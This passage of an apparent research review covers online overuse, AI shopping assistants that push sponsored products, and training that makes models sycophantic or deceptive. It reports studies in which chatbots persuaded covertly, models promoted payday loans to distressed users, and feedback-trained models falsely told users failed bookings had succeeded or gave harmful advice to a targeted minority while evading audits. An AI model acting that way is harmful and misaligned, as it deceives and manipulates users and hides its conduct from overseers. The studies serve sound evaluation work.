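If people waste much of their time online, cutting back should make them feel better, and experiments suggest that it does slightly. In *Digital Addiction*, the payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could have been due to chance. People found it easier to concentrate, but the study detected no change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the larger effect is 25% to 40% as large as that of psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy. Other experiments, in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for several weeks, produced gains of 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations.

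Effects of this size are hard to reconcile with the claim that social media makes most adults miserable, but they are consistent with overuse. Someone can spend half an hour a day on social media that she would rather have spent on something else without becoming measurably less happy. Both treatments reduced how often people said they had used their phones longer than intended or lost sleep because of them.

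Removing content that raises engagement can do harm. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of their 664 participants. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression had worsened by 0.15 standard deviations among those with the filter, compared with the rest. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of harmless posts at random had no such effect, so the harm did not come from disrupting the feed.

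The filter also made people lonelier. It did more harm when more of a person's feed came from ordinary users rather than celebrities or institutions, and almost none to people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion revolves around topics more than personal ties. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that people often learn from abusive posts what their friends are arguing about. This is a serious objection to the view that anything that raises engagement at the expense of courtesy must be bad for users. But the friends could still see the posts, so people with the filter may have suffered partly because they alone had missed the argument, just as a student would if she gave up TikTok by herself. A platform that hid the posts from everyone might get a different result.

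The evidence on heavy chatbot use is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from OpenAI and MIT with 981 participants. The researchers randomly varied whether people used text or one of two voices, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people.

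However, the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, and lonely people may simply use it more. Other work has found that talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness, at least in the short term. A trial that paid a random group to use their chatbot less, as Allcott and colleagues did with phone apps, would test whether chatbot use itself affects loneliness.

### Short trials with volunteers

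More than three million people saw the advertisements that recruited participants for *Digital Addiction*. About 26,000 clicked, and 1,933 supplied the data in the final analysis. The advertisements did not mention phone use, to avoid attracting people who were already worried about it, but people who let researchers track their phones for three months may still be unusual. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble American adults in characteristics such as age and education, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased, though reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. All the participants were adults, and they took part before short videos had spread to most platforms.

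An experiment of a few weeks cannot show how a lasting change would affect people. After a year with less social media, they might value the calm or regret losing touch with friends. Allcott and colleagues could not estimate either effect, so their figure for the annual loss assumes that neither occurs.

These trials also intervened on the phones of scattered individuals, while the people around them used theirs as before. If one person's posts and replies draw her friends back to an app, a measure that reduced everyone's use would have larger effects than any of these experiments could detect. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study put a price on a campus without TikTok, but none of them had lived on one, so they may have misjudged how much they would like it.

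## Experiments with AI that sells

A shopping assistant is an AI system that recommends or buys products in conversation with a user. Unlike a social media feed, it can argue for what it shows people. It can ask a customer what she likes and then describe each product to suit her. Recent experiments have measured how much this changes what people choose, and whether they notice.

### A bookshop with secret sponsors

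*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly picked a random fifth of the books each person saw to be the sponsored ones.

In the first study, some participants used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. Others used a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally. A third group used the same chatbot, but instructed to steer people towards the sponsored books. Two weeks later, a second study tested two variations of this persuasive chatbot. In one, participants received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored"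 label. In the other, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its persuasion. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and results did not clearly differ between them.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
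| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat told to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

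People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from search to chat raised the share who picked one by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance, while instructing the model to persuade raised it by another 34. The risk to customers comes from the operator's instructions to the model, which customers can't see, and the chat window itself seems to add little.

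Records of ordinary chatbot use fit this, though they are weak evidence. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, searched 279 chatbot replies to apparent purchase requests for phrases such as "add to cart" and "book a demo", and found none. A search for stock phrases would miss subtler selling, and Tannenbaum works for a company with a commercial interest in how AI sells.

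When Salvi and colleagues' models were told to sell sponsored books, they did much of their selling by neglecting the other books. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They praised sponsored books in superlatives and tied them to the reader's stated tastes, while giving the others caveats or a line or two of flat description. Conversations with more caveats about the other books were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the link may not be causal, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation. Provably false praise was rare, so a regulator checking each sentence for truth would have found little to object to.

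### A book or a dollar

After participants had chosen, the researchers offered them a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in every version of the shop, and the differences between versions could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had really convinced people, since those who had merely given in would have taken the money.

However, the test could hardly have found much harm, because the software picked sponsored books at random from those that matched the reader's request. They were therefore about as suitable, on average, as the other matches. A real shop would promote the books with the highest margins, or the ones it couldn't otherwise sell. In every group, most people also preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, so few can have cared much which book it was. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can steer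 a choice, but it provides little evidence of how much steering harms the customer.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. Among people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. Most people therefore stood by their choice. Some of those who changed their minds may have been reacting less to the book than to the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation.

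### Secrecy costs sales

Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%. The models became less obvious by cutting back on the tactics that had worked. They appealed to the reader's tastes about half as often, and the gap in length between descriptions shrank from 67 words to 29.

When the chatbot persuaded without further instructions, 22.3% of participants said they had noticed some bias, compared with 14.6% when it tried to hide its bias. For every 100 customers, hiding the bias therefore prevents about 8 from becoming suspicious but loses about 20 sponsored sales. This benefits a firm only if each suspicious customer costs it more than two or three sponsored sales. Most participants reported no bias in either case, so firms have little need to ask for concealment.

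Covert persuasion has been much weaker in politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved their opinions 0.034 standard deviations toward the chatbot's position, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the two effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

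Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few openings. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. But this does not explain everything, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. Each attempt may also have been too brief to persuade. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

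Shoppers give a chatbot the chance to persuade them when they ask what to buy. Such requests are also rare, at about 2% of ChatGPT conversations according to 2025 data cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), but they come when people are about to choose, often among products they have never heard of. The chatbot has no settled opinion to overcome, and its influence needs to last only until they pay. These differences probably explain why secret persuasion still raised sponsored choices by 14 points over neutral chat in the bookshop, so the political result should not reassure us much about shopping.

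Velez and colleagues also found that users rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or continue using it. These users sent about as many messages as the control group, but the researchers were paying everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason to stay.

### AI against professional fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 18 professional canvassers, hired from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or with a chatbot that discussed something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the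 AI by 21.3p.

The money was real, but it was a small windfall, and canvassers normally work by voice, often face to face. When participants got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. A fading effect matters less for selling than for politics, because a sale is complete when the customer pays. A customer who bought a subscription may also keep paying long after the persuasion has worn off.

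Earlier experiments in the same project, on political opinions, suggest that the AI's advantage comes from writing more, and faster, than people do. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. The bookshop models likewise wrote more about what they were promoting. An operator could therefore make a sales chatbot less persuasive by limiting how much it writes, though customers would also get less information.

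AI can also write the adverts that people see outside a conversation. In *LLM-Generated Ads* by Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), 400 people compared adverts tailored to personality traits and chose the AI's versions about as often as those by human experts. Another 800 people compared adverts built on general principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or popularity, and preferred the AI's 59.1% of the time. Participants who correctly recognised an advert as AI-made liked it less. The study measured which adverts people preferred, not what they would buy. The larger commercial change may be the lower cost, since a firm can now produce and test hundreds of versions for almost nothing.

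### "Sponsored" labels in chat

The usual legal remedy for hidden advertising is to label it. In the bookshop experiment, the warning and labels together lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, and the two groups took part weeks apart, so labels may have some effect. But even a 15-point fall would have left 46% of participants choosing a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% for neutral chat.

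The labelled group's detection score was 35.1%, but Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels without concluding that the chatbot's advice about the sponsored books was biased. A label on a search result shows readers which item to be sceptical of, whereas the chatbot's attempt to sell affected how it described every book, including those without a label. Some models even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

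Warnings about flattery have had a similar result. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested them on 2,610 people using a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters or agrees with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to return to it, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

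Honest labelling of the adverts in a chatbot's answers can lose a firm goodwill while doing little to protect its customers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ads that Talk Back*, found that many participants treated the chatbot as an authority and might not scrutinise its suggestions as they would an advert on a web page. Meguellati and colleagues, summarising that study, report that people often missed unlabelled adverts, but trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive when the adverts were labelled. In a survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), only 4.2% considered adverts in AI answers acceptable. A firm that cares only about revenue will therefore label its adverts no more clearly than the law requires.

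### When the sponsor's flight costs twice as much

The bookshop's sponsored titles were, on average, no worse than the others. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a choice where the sponsor's product was clearly worse for the user. The instructions described the model as a booking assistant for a site with sponsoring airlines. A simulated user asked for a flight to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten openly available models and two older ones from OpenAI.

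The ten open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 81%. In another test, models were instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small, costly, short-term loans, to a user who described being in financial distress. Each of the two OpenAI models promoted the loans in all 100 of its trials, and the open models did so in 95.8% of trials. Larger and newer models may behave differently, but these results show that an operator can't rely on every model to protect customers from the operator's own instructions.

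Recommendations of the expensive flight almost disappeared when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, falling to 1.0% among the open models and to zero among OpenAI's. The table puts the two prices side by side, much as showing full prices from the start helped StubHub's customers. This remedy depends on the user knowing to ask and on the operator not having told the model to slant its tables too. It also suits choices where the better option is plainly cheaper, whereas comparing price and length would not have helped much in choosing a novel.

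Such tests are easy to get wrong. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the model grading the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the software recorded "unclear" every time. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original results implied about 65%.

### When the buyer is an AI

Some people let an AI agent compare products and buy for them, so sellers have begun to aim their persuasion at software. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what a line of sales copy is worth to a seller when the shopper is a model. They gave it two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. Then they raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model still chooses the product at a price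 premium of *g*, then:

value of the sentence = the smallest *g* at which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½

The researchers ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using six product pairs for headphones and six for coffee machines. They swapped the order of the products and the position of the sentence equally often, because models tend to pick whatever comes first. The table shows the headphone results for three of the models.

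| Sentence in the product's description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it") | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

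For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the best-seller claim was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the claim every time. It chose a product with a dull factual sentence almost as often, though that sentence was worth only 2% of the price. In an audit that counted choices at equal prices, the two would therefore have looked about equally powerful.

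The figures also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some of the promoted products at more than double the price, largely because price barely affected its choices. And choosing between two matched products is much simpler than real shopping, where an agent can read reviews and look elsewhere.

Whether any of this is manipulation depends partly on the sentence the seller uses. A best-seller claim may be true and useful, and a buyer might reasonably pay a little more for a popular product. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, so a 22% premium for the first wording can only reflect a weakness in how the model decides. The user who would pay the extra $29 never read the sentence, so she has not been fooled in the ordinary sense. Still, the seller exploits a flaw in her agent's judgement at her expense.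 It makes most sense to treat her as the one wronged, like a client whose adviser falls for a sales pitch.

Auditors can detect this kind of influence by testing the agent on thousands of near-identical choices, more than a human shopper would tolerate. Asking users what they noticed, as Salvi and colleagues did, will not reveal it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that small edits to a product's title could change how often agents bought it. It also found that a model update could shift demand even when no seller had changed anything, so auditors need to repeat the tests often.

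The same study found that a "Sponsored" tag made AI shoppers less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" tag made them much more likely to. So a "Sponsored" label may protect people who delegate their shopping to AI, even though it did little for readers in the bookshop. A platform that earns money from sponsors would then have a reason to hide the tag from agents or to sell subtler forms of promotion.

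*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that because AI shopping agents favour what they see first, a platform can profit by auctioning the top places to sellers, even if it doesn't know why those places sell so well. It cites an experiment in which answering first gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. Human shoppers' biases vary from person to person, but copies of one model share the same bias, so a seller who finds it can exploit every customer who uses that model.

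### The value of a good recommendation

AI may be able to save shoppers time, as an attentive shop assistant can. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) studied 40 people using AI shopping assistants, and many praised how quickly the assistant found relevant products. In *ConvApparel* (2026), people shopped for clothes with either a good conversational recommender or a deliberately bad one, and more of those with the good one found something they would consider buying.

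Neither result establishes that people buy better things with an assistant than without. A good recommender should beat one designed to be bad, and the 40 shoppers' praise doesn't measure how well their purchases turned out. The bookshop experiment is a fairer comparison because its search engine and neutral chatbot drew on the same catalogue in the same way. People enjoyed the chatbot more, but they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to keep it. An assistant may struggle to improve how people choose books, since regular readers already know what they like. It could help someone choosing a boiler or a pension much more.

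Controlling the operator's instructions would therefore be more sensible than banning AI recommendations, because the harm depends on those instructions and a ban would also remove a benefit that may be large. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating the system that recommends products from the seller's commercial aims, having independent auditors inspect chatbots' instructions, and limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use.

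### Large purchases, returns and unknown instructions

Nobody in these experiments spent much of their own money. A person buying a car would probably compare options more carefully than one choosing a free eBook, but would also have more to lose and might know less about the product. The Indian insurance agents gave bad advice on a purchase worth years of savings, so high stakes alone do not protect customers.

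Like the tests of dark patterns, most of the shopping experiments covered a single session, so they can't show whether trust in an assistant grows with use. Data on returned goods would help show which purchases people regret, although many people never send back a cheap item they dislike, and a flight can't be returned once taken. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) follows real people from a chatbot's recommendation to the brand's pages, but it does not randomise who receives a recommendation. Someone who asks a chatbot about running shoes might have visited the maker's website anyway.

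The biggest gap in the evidence is about the assistants that people actually use. In the experiments, researchers wrote the instructions and could compare a model's behaviour with and without them, which outsiders can't do with a commercial chatbot. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* collected answers to 117 real shopping questions from the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, because shoppers use those rather than the versions for software developers. If such an audit finds that a chatbot favours one brand of phone, it can't show whether the cause is a commercial deal, the model's training data or the quality of the phone.

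A retailer could settle much of this by randomly assigning real customers to an assistant told to find the best match or one told to maximise sales. It would need to count returns, complaints and repeat purchases over the following year, as well as sales in the first week.

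## What AI models learn when trained on approval, sales or engagement

In the bookshop experiment, researchers told the chatbots which books to sell. A developer can also end up with a pushy or flattering model without asking for one, by training it on a score that pushiness or flattery raises, such as users' ratings, completed sales or time spent chatting.

### How ratings change a model's replies

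A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The rewards reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. As with commission in the multitask model, rewarding one of these strongly can make answers worse on the others.

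Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose the model gives reply *y* with probability *p*(*y*) before training, and the reply earns a reward *r*(*y*). In an idealised version of the training:

new probability of *y* = *p*(*y*) · e^(*βr*(*y*)) / *Z*

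Here *β* measures how hard the developer pushes for reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with a certain false belief 20% of the time and correcting it otherwise. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting, the trained model will agree 40% of the time at *β* = 1 and 83% at *β* = 3. A model that started out agreeing 0.1% of the time would agree only 2% of the time at *β* = 3. The same biased ratings therefore do the most damage where the model already gave both answers fairly often.

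Training can make a model flatter more even if flattery scores lower on average. Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0 and the tenth is charming enough to score 3. Flattery then averages only 0.3. If the model starts out flattering in half its replies, light training (*β* = 0.5) reduces that share to 45%, but heavier training (*β* = 2) raises it to 85%. A light trial run could therefore mislead a developer about the effect of heavier training.

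Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. To do this, the developer would need a reliable way to detect when the model agrees with false beliefs. The change also would not remove any sycophancy the model had before this stage of training.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. A copy of the same model simulated the users' feedback in most settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so in one. The researchers collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on the latest version, trained it on them, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

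In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down to replies that mentioned the error. After training, the model often told users the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rewarded the model for giving it. The model began to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

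Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The trained model encouraged that 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart by the background information that came with each conversation, and still did so when that information did not describe the 2% as gullible.

An average rating would not reveal this harm, because the affected users are pleased and nobody else notices a change. A sample of conversations might not reveal it either. If the model gives harmful advice to 2% of users, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed no difference between this model and the original.

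The remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues used ordinary safety examples for up to three-quarters of the training data, which improved the model's scores on standard tests but barely reduced the harmful advice. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, the trained model then stopped lying about successful bookings but steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

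The results show that a small group's ratings can produce behaviour that only this group sees. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the results don't show how often real users do. Training had similar effects on Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has about three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

### Training to win customers, voters and followers

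In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people with different biographies compared two versions of each text, gave their thoughts and picked one. The researchers then trained the models on the winning texts and, in a method they call text feedback, also on the audience's comments. They had instructed the models to stay truthful.

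The table shows the results of training with text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win half of its contests against its untrained version. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which texts misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
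| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% figure raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 6.3% is a lead in head-to-head contests, which involved no real purchases.

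The evidence of deception in sales is weaker than it appears from the percentages. Llama's increase amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o graded each set of pitches three times, and the trained and untrained models scored the same in two of the three gradings. The evidence is much stronger for disinformation on social media, which rose from about 17 of Qwen's 1,024 posts to 49. In one example from the paper, a model trained with text feedback reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78.

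El and Zou repeated the work with an audience described by age, income and other demographics. On average, misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections rose again. Election disinformation did not change overall, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Training a model to win over an audience can therefore make it less honest, but how much depends on the model and on what the audience rewards.

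Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), but they had no products to check the descriptions against. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although silicone wasn't in the information it was given. A customer who received a hard plastic case might return it, and if the shop trained its model on sales minus returns, that return would count against the claim. This training would do less to discourage claims that customers can't check.

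### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

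The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes, which included new ways of using memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial when tested separately. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

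The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the model. The A/B test had the same weakness as the film service's test of its cancel button, because it measured approval and use without measuring whether the new replies were good for people.

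Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat personality and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to let volunteers try some models early. These changes apply to release decisions and do not rule out using thumbs-up ratings as a reward, a signal OpenAI still describes as often useful.

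OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the theory, but it is the company's own early assessment. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without them and compare the two. Its account includes neither such a comparison nor the weight given to the ratings.

### Whether ratings are the main cause

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the usual explanation for sycophancy, that it comes from training with human preferences. They used three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Models fine-tuned only on example answers were already about as sycophantic, on average, as the finished ones. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

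Training can increase one kind of sycophancy while reducing another. Models trained only to predict text scored between 41% and 53% on a test of social flattery, such as accepting a user's framing of a quarrel. After training on example answers, they scored between 75% and 84%, but they became less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may be more to blame than users' tastes.

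This does not rule out ratings as a cause of GPT-4o's flattery, because none of the three models was trained on ChatGPT's thumbs-up data. Developers also take some of their example answers from existing models. If ratings made an earlier model flatter users, a later model could learn to do the same from that model's answers.

Human preferences themselves are only mildly biased toward agreeable replies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of people's comparisons between replies. In one, HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The gap was smaller in the other two, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

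But the collections differed sharply in how much people favoured agreeable replies to users' mistaken moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the reply it prefers, the gap in favour of agreeable replies was 23 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries to study differing values, the gap was slightly negative. Developers can therefore reduce the pressure on a model to flatter by changing whom they ask to judge replies and how they ask them.

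Bhattacharjee and colleagues also built a test called SycoDrift, with 3,298 messages written to draw out agreement, and ran it on 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The SycoDrift result is evidence of one, although the users and their profiles were synthetic. It also means a firm can make an assistant more sycophantic after training by personalising it.

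### How people respond to flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

In one of the paper's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those it affirmed felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by half a point. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, affirmation had just as much effect on people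 who knew that an AI had written it.

Nobody independently judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The comparison chatbot also criticised people, and they may have disliked the criticism without wanting flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. When 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging version were more likely to praise its objectivity.

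The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day. At the end, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had used a neutral one. The difference is small, but it appeared after only three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot's users did not spend less time with other people.

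More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy or improve an email. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing each version for a wrong answer. The version told to be objective was accurate 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most sycophantic 9%. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the default. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default, but with only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a modest difference.

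If that pattern holds more widely, making a typical model more sycophantic would do little to raise a developer's ratings, while making it less sycophantic would lower them. Competition for approval would then keep flattery at its current level even if no firm tried to increase it. The objective version did not lead to better emails either, so users would have had little immediate reason to change their minds about it.

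### Testing models for dark patterns

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 chatbot models from 2024 or earlier with 660 prompts, each designed to elicit one of six kinds of behaviour. Three of the 14 models marked all the replies. On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour the prompt was designed to elicit, ranging from 30% to 61% across models.

The most common behaviour was "sneaking", at 79%, in which the model changes the meaning of a text it was asked to summarise or rephrase. Next was "user retention", at 77%, in which the model tries to befriend the user in ways that may misrepresent what a chatbot is. Models favoured their developer's own products in 29% of replies to the relevant prompts. These rates come from provocative prompts, so they do not estimate how often ordinary users encounter the behaviour.

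DarkBench found sycophancy in only 13% of replies, far below the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts. The figures aren't directly comparable, because DarkBench counts dishonesty that reinforces a user's existing views, while Cheng and colleagues count endorsement of what a user did. A developer could therefore report a low sycophancy score for a model that regularly takes its users' side in quarrels.

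Kran and colleagues' test records what a model writes but not why, so it can't establish their conclusion that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products. Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 93% on user retention, so a friendly manner need not come from a plan to keep subscribers. The test also left out the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, which could make the behaviour more or less common.

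### Simulated users and undisclosed rewards

Simulated users cost little and let researchers study harmful training without exposing anyone to it. But their feedback covers only a conversation or two, so it misses later consequences, such as a real customer discovering that a booking never existed. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding the model over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable. None of these studies trained a model to bring real people back day after day, so there is little direct evidence of what training on long-term engagement would produce.

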